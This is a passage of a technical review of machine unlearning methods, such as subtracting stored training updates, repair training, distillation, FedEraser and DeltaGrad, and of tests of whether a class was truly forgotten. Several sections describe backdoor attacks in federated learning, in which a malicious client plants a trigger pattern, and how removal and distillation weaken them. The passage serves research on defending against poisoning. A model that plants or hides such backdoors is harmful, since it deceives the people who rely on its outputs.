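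Repair training is the simplest explanation for the high retained accuracy. If Zheng and colleagues repaired the network before measuring accuracy, their results would not contradict those of Gogineni and Nadimi, who measured it before any repair. Zheng and colleagues' figures for amnesiac unlearning are also close to those for training the original network further on retained data alone. On CIFAR-10, retained accuracy after one class was removed was 76.31% with amnesiac unlearning and 76.95% with further training. After three classes were removed, it was 80.14% and 80.06%.

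If the batches were randomly mixed, the repair would have started from untrained weights and amounted to retraining from scratch, so the amnesiac log would have served no purpose. A short repair could be enough only if much of the original training survived the subtraction. This could happen with sorted batches, separate records for each image or subtraction of only some affected updates. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 0.94%, compared with 0.08% after retraining. The difference might be a trace of the original training, but it is too small to be strong evidence, given the odd MNIST results.

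Accuracy on the retained classes, measured after the subtraction but before any further training, would show whether repair accounts for the difference. The share of training updates subtracted would then help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Gogineni and Nadimi report this accuracy but not the share of updates, and Zheng and colleagues report neither.

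## Repairing the damage or subtracting less

Several remedies can bring accuracy on the retained classes close to that of a retrained network. They differ in what the owner must have kept and in how much computation they take, and some take about as much as retraining.

### Repair training

Repair training can work quickly because subtraction overshoots most where the loss curves steeply, and gradient descent corrects errors fastest in those same directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps remove about 65% of an error in a direction of curvature 1, but only 1% in a direction of curvature 0.01. The slow correction in flatter directions matters less because overshooting causes little error there. However, when batches mix the removed class with retained examples, subtraction also removes training on the retained examples, and repair may be slow to restore what that training contributed.

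Graves and colleagues plot a quick recovery on CIFAR-100 after "a small amount of training", but don't say how many epochs that was. They had subtracted the updates from only about 6% of the batches, so most of the original training was still in the weights.

With random batches, repairing the model after removing a CIFAR-10 class amounts to retraining from scratch. Even with sorted batches, repair may not require less training than starting over. In the earlier one-weight example, subtraction left the weight at −0.75, and the target for retained batches was 2. Retraining reaches 1.5 in two steps. Repair moves the weight to 0.63, 1.31 and then 1.66, so it needs three steps to get at least as close.

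A repair that needs retained data also weakens the case for keeping a log of updates, since an owner who still has that data could relabel the forgotten class or retrain instead. In Gogineni and Nadimi's experiments, relabelling without any retained data left a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 only about four points below a retrained model.

Subtraction is faster because it avoids a few epochs of training on relabelled data, but for a network that trains in minutes, that saving hardly justifies storing such a large log of updates.

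### Distillation after subtraction

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server adds the average change to the model. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to improve next-word prediction.

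The server in this system receives a separate update from each client, so it can record them without mixing one client's training with another's. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, remove client i by subtracting its share of every round:

$$M' = M_F - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{F-1}\Delta M_t^{\,i}$$

Here M_F is the final model, N is the number of clients, and ΔM is the change client i sent in round t. The formula treats the client as if it had taken part but always returned a change of zero. Wu and colleagues rejected averaging over the other N − 1 clients because it would enlarge all the remaining updates and add further error.

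They tested the method on a client that had planted a backdoor. This client added a small pattern to some of its images and trained the model to misclassify them, for example to label a marked truck as a car. They used ten clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Before | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained |
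|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 52.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 10.0% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.0% | 3.9% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

The CIFAR-10 result helps separate the two sources of damage, because accuracy fell to chance even though the subtracted updates contained no training by the other nine clients. Subtraction can therefore ruin a network without removing any direct training on the data to be kept. This probably happened because the other clients had adapted in later rounds to the changes that the server then cancelled. On MNIST, accuracy after subtraction tended to fall slightly with more rounds of training, which fits this explanation. The damage may be worse than it would be from removing an honest client, because the other clients were partly counteracting the backdoor.

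Wu and colleagues then repaired the model by distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The old model is the teacher and the damaged model is the student. Both receive the same unlabelled images, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. To make the probabilities more informative, Wu and colleagues divide each class's score z by a temperature T before converting it:

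$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores a picture of a truck 5 for "truck", 3 for "automobile" and 0 for "ship". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 1%. At a temperature of 5, they are 49%, 33% and 18%. The student can learn from the second set that trucks look more like automobiles than like ships, which it could not learn from a plain label.

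The server needed only as many unlabelled images as one client held, and on MNIST the accuracy came back within five epochs.

The backdoored model can serve as the teacher because only the attacker's pattern triggers the backdoor, and the distillation images don't contain that pattern. The student therefore copies only the teacher's normal behaviour. After distillation, the backdoor worked on 0% of marked images on MNIST and GTSRB, and on 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Retraining gave 7.0% on CIFAR-10, because a network that is wrong a fifth of the time will misclassify some trucks as cars even without a backdoor.

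*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, reports a fuller set of experiments. It compares distillation with repair training by the remaining clients, and also tests distillation into a new network with random weights, which skips subtraction. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Dataset and network | After subtraction | Repair training | Distillation | Distillation into a new network | Retrained |
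|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 93.6% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | 25.9% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 32.9% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 26.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 37.3% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 68.4% | 77.8% |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 11.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| IMDB reviews, DistilBERT | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 92.4% |
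| Yelp reviews, DistilBERT | 51.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 58.0% | 61.9% |

Repair training and distillation both matched retraining to within about two points. Repair training took less time than retraining, but Wu and colleagues call the improvement limited, which supports the objection that the two compete. Distillation was much faster because it ran entirely on the server.

On CIFAR-10, starting from the damaged network gave 6 to 11 points more than starting from random weights, so a network that classifies only a third of images correctly can still retain a lot of useful training. Subtraction did much less damage on the two language tasks, which started from a pretrained model, DistilBERT. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and Thudi and colleagues linked shorter distances to smaller errors in their experiments.

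Subtraction was also necessary for removing the backdoor. When the other clients continued training the original model without it, the backdoor still worked on 76% to 100% of marked inputs. Distillation probably helped remove the backdoor too. In one test with four attackers, subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors working, and distillation then weakened those three. But when the four attackers had each trained the model on part of a single pattern, the full pattern still triggered the backdoor after the server had subtracted one attacker's updates and applied distillation.

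Removing a class this way would be harder than removing a backdoor. A teacher that recognises automobiles will pass that ability on to the student if the unlabelled images include automobiles, so the owner would have to filter those images out. Pictures of trucks would also be a problem, because the softened teacher in the example above gives "automobile" a probability of 33% on a truck, and the student would learn to do the same. The owner could drop the automobile score before computing the probabilities, but Wu and colleagues removed clients rather than classes and did not test this.

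Their closest test added marked images to the distillation data on MNIST. The backdoor stayed inactive as long as these images made up less than 10% of the data. An unfiltered sample of CIFAR-10 would be about 10% automobiles, though the two cases are not directly comparable.

The other difficulty is finding suitable images. Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024), in *FedQUIT*, argue that distillation needs public data resembling the clients' data, and that assuming such data exist is unrealistic. In the image experiments above, the distillation images came from the same collections as the training images, so the conditions were close to ideal.

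### Subtracting part of each update

Partial amnesiac unlearning avoids repair by subtracting less in the first place. Gogineni and Nadimi split each recorded update into layers and multiply each layer's part by a mask of zeros and ones:

$$\tilde\Delta_{l,t} = P_l \odot \Delta_{l,t}, \qquad \theta' = \theta_T - \sum_{t\in A(F)} \tilde\Delta_t$$

Here Δ_{l,t} is the part of update t in layer l, P_l is that layer's mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The owner stores and later subtracts the update entries where the mask is 1 and discards the rest. If every entry of the mask is 1, this is ordinary amnesiac unlearning.

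Gogineni and Nadimi discard about 90% of each update's entries in the first layers and 40% to 50% in the final ones. They reason that early layers detect general features, such as edges, that every class needs, while later layers are more specific to particular classes. They prune only the weight updates and leave the bias updates intact.

They also applied the idea to relabelling, by letting each training epoch change only some of the weights. The table compares accuracy on the retained classes for both partial methods. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero after partial subtraction and at most 2.7% after partial relabelling.

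| Dataset | Network | Partial subtraction | Partial relabelling | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP | 95.39% | 93.39% | 97.85% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 97.11% | 90.62% | 97.80% |
| MNIST | ResNet-9 | 98.62% | 98.20% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 75.46% | 66.31% | 77.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 73.72% | 70.85% | 73.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple ViT | 63.27% | 67.11% | 65.77% |
| SVHN | VGG19 | 90.12% | 89.31% | 93.72% |
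| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 89.57% | 88.29% | 92.23% |
| SVHN | Simple ViT | 88.39% | 84.82% | 90.50% |
| OrganAMNIST | AlexNet | 81.30% | 80.37% | 87.71% |
| OrganAMNIST | ResNet-50 | 89.89% | 94.15% | 92.79% |
| OrganAMNIST | ViT-Large | 85.00% | 84.62% | 86.77% |

On average, partial subtraction ended 2.3 points below retraining, compared with 55 for full subtraction. Partial relabelling, which needs no log, ended 3.9 points below, so the advantage of using the log was less than two points.

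The losses are still uneven across classes, which the averages don't show. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 matched the retrained network overall but recognised only 44.7% of birds, compared with 60.8% after ordinary relabelling. The VGG19 on SVHN recognised 56.9% of eights.

Gogineni and Nadimi tried three ways of choosing which entries to discard. Random pruning picks them at random within each layer, magnitude pruning discards the smallest entries in each layer, and global pruning discards the least important entries across the whole network. Random pruning preserved the most accuracy on the retained classes. Keeping the largest values, which usually works best in pruning, does the most damage here because the owner subtracts whatever the mask keeps.

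The subtractions being compared therefore differ in size. If a layer's entries follow a bell curve, the largest tenth hold about 44% of the update's squared length, while a random tenth hold about 10%. Random pruning may have done better only because it subtracted less.

Random pruning is close to multiplying the whole update by a constant. If the owner draws a new mask for every batch, and each mask keeps a random quarter of the entries, the subtraction removes on average a quarter of each weight's recorded change, with random noise around that average. Gogineni and Nadimi did not compare their method with scaling each layer's total. Scaling would add no noise, and with one running total per class it would need about 45 MB per class for a ResNet-18.

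Scaling down the subtraction makes sense because later training has often undone part of an update. In the one-weight example, half of the forgotten update remained, so subtracting half of the update gives 1.5, the same weight as retraining. Gogineni and Nadimi instead explain their results by the retained data that share the affected batches, and both explanations could be right. The correct fraction depends on the direction in weight space and on how much training came afterwards. After ten more steps on retained data in the same example, it would be almost zero. A mask with one fixed percentage per layer does not adjust for these differences.

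Their reasons for treating layers differently are not entirely consistent either. They protect the early layers when subtracting, but for relabelling they recommend changing the early layers most and protecting the later ones. They also did not test random pruning at the same rate in every layer, which would show whether the layer-by-layer schedule matters.

Partial subtraction does not solve the problem of random batches. When every batch contains examples of every class, the total to subtract is the same whether the owner wants to remove cats or trucks. Subtracting a random part of that total would weaken every class, not just the one being removed.

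### How far to prune

Gogineni and Nadimi prune as many entries as they can while keeping accuracy on the forgotten class at zero. The limit ranged from about 62% to 96% of entries, depending on the network. With more pruning, the network still recognises some images of the class.

This rule selects the smallest subtraction that hides the class. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so a class's accuracy can fall to zero while its score remains a close second. Suppose a network gives a picture of an automobile scores of 12 for "automobile" and 9 for "truck". Lowering the first score to 8.9 makes the answer wrong, but the network may still give pictures of automobiles a much higher "automobile" score than pictures of trucks, in which case it can still tell the two apart.

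Most of the recorded training also stays in the weights. With 90% pruning, nine-tenths of the entries from affected updates remain in the first layers and roughly half in the last. Some of that training came from retained examples, which is why accuracy on them stays high, but the rest came from the forgotten class. The rule also leaves the network close to recognising the class again, since slightly heavier pruning would have let it do so.

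Comparing the result with a retrained network might be a better rule, but an owner who already had that network wouldn't need subtraction. In their introduction, Gogineni and Nadimi name membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data, as a key measure, but they report only accuracy in their results.

There is also the practical problem that the owner discards entries during training, before any deletion request, but can check the rule only after subtracting. An owner who prunes too heavily cannot get the missing entries back. Storing lightly pruned updates avoids this, since the owner can always prune further later, but it saves much less storage.

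That saving averaged 75%. The owner also has to record the positions of the stored entries, which takes one bit per weight for each update, or about 5.5 GB for the 3,910 updates of a ten-epoch ResNet-18 run. If the masks are random, the owner can store the random seed instead of the positions.

### Correcting the retained updates

Subtraction leaves the retained updates unchanged, although training without the forgotten data would have produced different ones. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces FedEraser, which corrects the retained updates. During federated training, the server saves the clients' updates from every second round. To remove a client, the server goes back to the starting model and works through the saved rounds again without that client.

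In each saved round, the remaining clients train briefly from the rebuilt model. The server combines the direction of this new update, Û, with the length of the saved one, U:

$$\tilde U = \lVert U\rVert\,\frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U\rVert}$$

It then averages the corrected updates and applies them. The first saved round needs no correction, because the forgotten client had not yet affected the starting model.

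In the one-weight example, the last retained batch originally lowered the weight by 1.75. Without the forgotten batch, the weight is 1 at that point, and the last batch should raise it. FedEraser corrects the direction of the update but keeps its old size, so the weight rises by 1.75 to 2.75. Retraining gives 1.5 and subtraction gives −0.75, so FedEraser reduces the error from 2.25 to 1.25.

Liu and colleagues compared FedEraser with a rebuild that added the saved updates without correcting them, which is essentially amnesiac unlearning. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, FedEraser reached 56.2% accuracy and the uncorrected rebuild reached 40.8%, while retraining scored about half a point more than FedEraser. Both rebuilds used updates from the same rounds, so the 15-point gap is good evidence that outdated updates substantially reduce accuracy. On the Adult income data, the final layer's weights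 differed in direction from the retrained model's by an average of 4.0 degrees with FedEraser and 10.6 degrees with the uncorrected rebuild.

FedEraser requires the remaining clients to do more training. On CIFAR-10, it took 751 seconds, compared with 3,010 seconds for retraining and 0.13 seconds for the uncorrected rebuild. It was about four times faster than retraining because it used half the rounds and half the usual training in each. Ng and colleagues point out that clients can leave a federated system at any time, and FedEraser cannot collect new updates from clients that have left.

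FedEraser's results on CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile. It reached 56.2% in the main test with 20 clients, but in a separate test of client numbers it reached only 32.4% with five clients and even less with 25.

DeltaGrad, which Yinjun Wu, Dobriban and Davidson introduced in 2020, corrects both the direction and the length of each step. The owner saves the weights and gradients from every step of training, then reruns training without the deleted examples. At most steps, DeltaGrad estimates the new gradient by adding the curvature times the difference between the new and old weights to the saved gradient. It computes the gradient exactly at regular intervals to stop errors from building up.

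In the example, the saved gradient at the last step is 3.5. The new weight is 4.5 lower and the curvature is 1, so the corrected gradient is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. The weight then rises from 1 to 1.5, exactly the value retraining gives, because the loss is quadratic.

DeltaGrad's record takes about twice the storage of an amnesiac log, since it includes both weights and gradients. The owner also needs the training data to compute the exact steps. Gogineni and Nadimi describe the method as suitable for small deletions and for smooth, strongly convex losses, so the usual guarantees don't apply to deep networks.

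### Computing the surviving effect in advance

Qiao and colleagues correct the amount to subtract and leave the retained updates unchanged. After training, they take each example's gradient at every step that used it and use the product formula described earlier to work out how much of its effect survived the later steps. They add up the results for each example and store the total, which has one number per weight. Deleting an example then takes a single addition to the weights, with no training data or gradient computation. To delete several examples, their stored totals are added together.

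They tested this on MNIST with very small models. After they removed 20% of the training examples one at a time, a convolutional network with 21,840 weights reached 91.50% accuracy, 2.25 points below retraining. For a simpler linear model, the gap was 0.25 points. All the deletions together took 0.03 seconds for the network, compared with about 692 seconds for retraining after each one.

However, the preparation took 534 seconds, so most of the work was still done, only before the requests arrived. The stored lists took up 0.08 GB, which implies a training set of only about 1,000 images. A ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 would need about 2,250 GB of storage.

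An owner who wanted to remove whole classes could instead store one list per class. But computing each list requires a product with the curvature at every later training step, and each product takes at least as long as computing a gradient. Preparing to remove one class would therefore take about as much computation as retraining without it, or more. The formula also becomes less accurate for large deletions. When Qiao and colleagues removed 30% of the examples, the predicted and actual changes in the network's loss on those examples had a correlation of 0.74.

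Qiao and colleagues also add random noise to the weights to hide the remaining error, which formally guarantees that the result is similar to retraining. For the convolutional network, they set the guarantee's main parameter, ε, to 100. This lets some outcomes be e^100 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the guarantee means very little in practice.

The stored lists could themselves reveal private information. Qiao and colleagues suggest that each user keep their own list and send it with a deletion request.

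The earlier method of Hara and colleagues works backwards, so it does not need a separate list for each example. It starts with a quantity of interest, such as the loss on validation images, and traces back through the saved training steps to find how each example changed it. One backward pass covers all the examples. The method can help an owner decide which examples to delete, but it does not remove their influence from the model, because it measures only their effect on that one quantity and does not produce new weights.

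This method needs the weights from every step, which take as much storage as an amnesiac log. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) found that going back only through the last epoch was also effective for finding harmful examples, which fits the evidence that late updates keep more of their effect. Storing only the last epoch would reduce the storage for the ten-epoch ResNet-18 run from about 175 GB to 17.5 GB, but deleting an example's whole influence would still require the earlier epochs.

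The table summarises the corrections, with the result that each gives in the one-weight example.

| Method | Final weight | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | −0.75 | Nothing | Log of updates |
| FedEraser | 2.75 | Direction of retained updates | New training by remaining clients |
| DeltaGrad | 1.5 | Direction and length of retained updates | Log of weights and gradients, plus a partial rerun |
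| Surviving effect | 1.5 | Amount subtracted | Heavy computation before any request |
| Retraining | 1.5 | – | Full training run |

### The move away from stored updates

Mora and colleagues report that early unlearning methods in federated learning relied on stored updates, while more recent ones avoid them for storage and privacy reasons. A server that keeps each client's history can link updates to particular people, and federated learning is supposed to use updates briefly and then discard them. For large language models, Rezaei and colleagues likewise replaced the update log with ordinary checkpoints. Gogineni and Nadimi's 2025 work still uses stored updates but aims to store less.

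FedQUIT, proposed by Mora and colleagues, needs no stored updates. The departing client trains the current model on its own data for one epoch, using a modified copy of that model's outputs as the teacher. The modification lowers the correct class's score to the lowest score and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining clients then resume normal training until accuracy recovers.

Mora and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and ten clients that each held a similar mix of images. They measured how far each method's result was from retraining in accuracy on the retained data, accuracy on the forgotten data, and the success of two membership inference attacks. FedEraser came closest, with an average gap of 2.0 points across the four measures. FedQUIT was second at 3.9, and the other five had gaps of about 12 to 14 points.

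Stored updates gave the most faithful result in this test, but FedEraser needed about 90 GB of storage, 2,000 times as much as FedQUIT. Compared with retraining, FedEraser halved computation and saved no communication, while FedQUIT reduced both about twentyfold.

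## Whether the subtracted class has been forgotten

Zero accuracy on the forgotten class may only mean the network is broken. When Becker and Liebig removed the digit 3 from networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the networks recognised none of the threes and only 13% of the other training images. Retrained networks also recognised no threes but classified all the other training images correctly.

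Zero accuracy on the removed images can be the wrong result. When Becker and Liebig removed only ten of the 100 images of the digit three, networks retrained without those ten still recognised all of them, because they had learned the digit from the other 90. After subtraction, the networks recognised none of the ten and only 19% of the images meant to stay.

A network can also misclassify examples of a class while keeping everything it learned about that class. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting the class's output from the final layer. The network can then never choose that label, but its hidden layers are unchanged. Becker and Liebig similarly note that resetting a network's final layers to random values ruins its accuracy but leaves information about the training data in the earlier layers.

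### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference often succeeds because networks tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. Graves and colleagues trained 16 "shadow" networks on CIFAR-100, so they knew which images each one had trained on. They then trained small attack networks to tell training images from other images using the shadow networks' output probabilities.

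They used this attack on a set of individual images before and after removing them from another network. The table shows recall, the share of these images that the attack identified as training data.

| Method | Before | Straight after subtraction | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, then repair training | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relabelling | 97.5% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
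| Training continued without the images | 97.5% | – | 9.2% | 5.9% | 0% |

The immediate drop to zero may partly reflect damage to the network. The recall figures match 116, 11 and 7 successes out of 119 images. If Graves and colleagues drew random batches from 50,000 images, removing 119 would mean subtracting the updates from about 4% of batches of 16, or 26% of batches of 128. Both are well above the 1% beyond which their network's accuracy fell quickly. A damaged network has low confidence on most images, so an attack that relies on confidence would also miss many retained training images. Graves and colleagues do not report the attack's recall on those images.

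Recall stayed at zero during five epochs of repair, which is better evidence of forgetting because the network should have become confident again in that time. But three epochs of continued training also brought recall down to zero, even though ten epochs of it had failed to remove a whole class.

Becker and Liebig also ran a membership attack, and the average membership probability it assigned to the forgotten images fell after every method they tried. One of these methods, Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, left the MNIST networks still recognising every image they were supposed to forget, so a lower probability does not show that a network has forgotten.

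A recall of zero may also be lower than retraining would give. Thudi and colleagues point out that an attack can wrongly flag the deleted record as part of a retrained network's training data. The attack's recall on the same images in a retrained network would therefore be a better target than zero, but Graves and colleagues did not measure it.

Thudi and colleagues tested whether a privacy score can show how close subtraction comes to retraining. They made 27 sets of three networks: an original, one retrained without a chosen image, and one with that image's updates subtracted. The sets differed in training length, batch size and learning rate. For each set, they computed a privacy risk score for the image. This score compares the image's loss with those of known training and test images with the same label to estimate the probability that the image was in the training data.

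The correlation between the score and the verification error, which is the distance between the weights after subtraction and the weights after retraining, was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. It should be positive if a low score means that subtraction came close to retraining. With so few networks, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The negative sign may be chance, but it could also come from subtracting too much, which leaves the weights further from the retrained ones and can also raise the loss on the removed image, making the image look less like training data.

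This test covered single images, not classes, and distance between weights is an imperfect standard. Even so, the test does not support using a privacy score to judge whether subtraction has matched retraining.

### Reconstructing an image of the class

A model inversion attack is an attempt to recover what a class looks like using only the trained network. Graves and colleagues started with faint noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise an MNIST network's confidence that the image was a 3. They then removed the digit from the network and repeated the attack as they trained it further on the other digits.

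After subtraction and one epoch of further training, the attack reconstructed a dark, jumbled image that still hinted at the shape of a 3. After five and ten epochs, the image was almost unrecognisable. Relabelling made the attack useless almost immediately. The faint shape left after subtraction is one reason Graves and colleagues recommend the method only for small deletions.

However, they judged the images by eye because they could not find a good measure of how recognisable an image is. They also ran several attacks on each network and kept the images that most resembled a 3. A network that had never seen a 3 might produce a similar hint of one, since fives and eights contain some of the same curves. They did not attack a network retrained from scratch without 3s, which would have shown whether the hint came from the removed data.

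Graves and colleagues warn that accuracy and these two attacks do not measure how much information about the data remains. A network can resist both attacks and still leak private information in some other way.

### An uncertainty score

Becker and Liebig wanted a test that needs neither an attack nor a retrained network. Their efficacy score uses the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to each forgotten image's correct label:

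$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{1}{\imath}, \qquad \imath = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here F is the set of forgotten images and θ the weights. A network that fits an image well usually has a small gradient on it, so forgetting should make the gradients larger and the score lower.

In one experiment, 20 networks were trained on each of two datasets, and between 1% and 100% of one class was removed by retraining or by subtraction. With retraining, the score fell as more of the class was removed. With subtraction, the score was usually below the original network's, but it rose as more of the class was removed. Subtracting a single image sometimes raised the score above the original network's.

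The rise reflects the network's return towards its untrained state. The score probably also favours confident mistakes. When shown a 3, an untrained network assigns each digit a probability of about 10%. A network that has lost only some of its updates may be almost certain that the 3 is another digit, which can produce a larger gradient and therefore a lower score.

The score was also inconsistent with the results of the membership attack. A lower score accompanied a less successful attack with retraining, but a more successful one with subtraction. Becker and Liebig conclude that their measure looks promising for methods that bring the weights closer to those of a retrained network, which subtraction does not do.

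They also interpret the score inconsistently, treating ι both as the information that the weights hold about the images and as the uncertainty about those images. Forgetting should reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, but a single number cannot both fall and rise.

### Working out which class is missing

Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to identify the missing class has access only to the unlearned network. For each label, the attacker starts with noise and searches for an image to which the network gives that label with high probability. The resulting images look meaningless to people. The network is usually very confident about the images made for retained labels and much less confident about those made for the removed label.

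With access to the weights, this method identified a single missing class almost perfectly, both after amnesiac unlearning and after retraining. When the attacker could only query the network, it judged roughly three-quarters of the classes correctly in both cases. That is a poor result, because the attacker labels each of the ten classes as removed or retained, and calling every class retained would be right 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues, however, use 50% as their baseline. Their other attacks, which compare the weights of the final layer, worked slightly better after retraining than after amnesiac unlearning.

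These attacks detect that a class is missing. The class is also missing from a network retrained without it, so the attacks' success is not evidence that traces of the class remain. The figures may not apply to ordinary subtraction, because Zheng and colleagues' networks lost no accuracy on the retained classes.

Even exact unlearning can reveal what an owner has deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers with fixed features and a final linear layer computed from sums over the training data. Unlike a recorded update in a neural network, each example's contribution to these sums does not depend on the other examples, so subtracting it and recomputing the layer gives the same classifier as retraining. Their method matched retraining in all 2,400 test deletions, but with hand-designed features the classifier was only about 49% accurate on CIFAR-10.

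Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tried to identify deleted records in a similar set of linear classifiers. Their attack did no better than chance when it had access to only the new classifier. When it also had the old one, it ranked deleted records above others about 95% of the time after 250 records were deleted, and almost always after only one was.

The same risk applies to amnesiac unlearning. The difference between the old and new weights is the sum of the subtracted updates, so anyone with both versions can compute that sum. Graves and colleagues assume that the attacker has no earlier version of the network.

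### Linear probes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a network's outputs can show that it has lost what it learned about a class. For any network, they construct another that gives the same outputs on every input but also contains all the features of the network before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. Accuracy tests and membership attacks that use only outputs would give the same results for both.

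A linear probe tests the features directly. The tester freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on the features from one layer, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the probe then recognises new images of the forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the cat class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested retraining, fine-tuning (further training of the original network), SalUn and a projection edit. SalUn is a form of relabelling that changes only selected weights. The projection edit removes the directions in feature space that best distinguish cats from the other classes. The last column of the table shows how many cats each network recognised after the researchers fitted a new final layer.

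| Network | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.2% | 83.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The retrained networks had never seen a cat labelled "cat", but their features still let the probe recognise about two-thirds of cats, probably because many of the features they had learned for recognising dogs, deer and horses also help to identify cats. Five retrained networks gave results between 64.6% and 67.2%, and a method that matches retraining should score close to this range. SalUn scored well above it, even though its accuracy on cats was zero. The projection edit removed more than retraining would have.

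Dehghani and colleagues found that probes can recover even more from retrained vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the original network recognised an average of 85.4% of the images in ten test classes. When they retrained the network without each class in turn, a probe still recognised 82.5%. Such transformers usually start from weights trained on a much larger image collection, which may explain why the retrained networks had such useful features. A tester who expected the probe to score zero would wrongly conclude that retraining had failed.

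The result can also depend on which layer is tested. After Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied a projection edit in an MNIST experiment, a probe at the edited layer recovered almost no information about the forgotten digit, but a probe one layer later recovered much of it. They therefore recommend comparing every layer with the same layer in retrained networks.

### Relearning tests

Another approach is to measure how easily a network relearns what it was supposed to forget. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a backdoor triggered by a small patch on an image. Editing the final layer reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 5%. One training step on 120 clean images and 8 images with the patch brought it back to 91%. A network that had never had the backdoor was still at 1% after one step, but it reached 20% after ten. The speed of relearning is therefore informative only when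 compared with that of a network that never had the backdoor.

Dehghani and colleagues developed a relearning test for classes that uses no real images. It works as follows:

1. The tester generates random feature vectors and lets the network's final layer assign each one to a retained class.
2. For each class, the tester keeps the vectors that the network is most confident about and gives the least certain ones the forgotten class's label.
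3. The tester trains only the final layer on these vectors, then measures its accuracy on real test images.

The uncertain vectors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. If real images of the forgotten class still have distinctive features in a similar direction, the new final layer may recognise them. The test uses no labelled images of the class, so it is less likely than a linear probe to create the ability it is meant to detect.

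The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with each of the ten classes removed in turn. Negative Gradient+ combines gradient ascent on the forgotten class with ordinary training on the others, and DELETE is a distillation method.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 32.0% |
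| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| Relabelling | 12.8% | 71.6% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |

DELETE and retraining both start at zero, but they differ by more than 60 percentage points after relearning. Fine-tuning comes very close to retraining in this test, although it was far from it in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' probe. The two studies may have fine-tuned their networks differently, and using labelled cat images gave the probe an advantage.

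A tester could raise accuracy on the forgotten class simply by assigning more images to it, so Dehghani and colleagues also take retained accuracy into account. Their relearning score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

where R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class and R_r is 1 minus any loss of retained accuracy. The average accuracies give a score of about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for retraining. Dehghani and colleagues treat the difference between a method's score and the retrained network's as stronger evidence of remaining traces than the method's score alone.

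A failed attempt at relearning does not prove that the class is gone. On CIFAR-100, the relearning test recovered an average accuracy of 61.4% after DELETE removed one class, but recovered nothing after it removed five together. Dehghani and colleagues warn that the multi-class version of the test is fragile, because the tester has to guess which synthetic vectors should represent which forgotten class.

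### What the tests might find after subtraction

Dehghani and colleagues tested ten methods, including relabelling, but none that subtracts recorded updates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also left update subtraction out of their CIFAR-10 class-removal experiment. The subtraction they study in detail is an exact method for linear classifiers.

The likely result depends on how much the owner subtracts. With randomly mixed batches, a CIFAR-10 network would return to its random starting weights. A probe might still do better than chance, because even random features preserve some differences between images, but it would probably do worse than on a retrained network. After repair training, its results should be similar to those on a retrained network.

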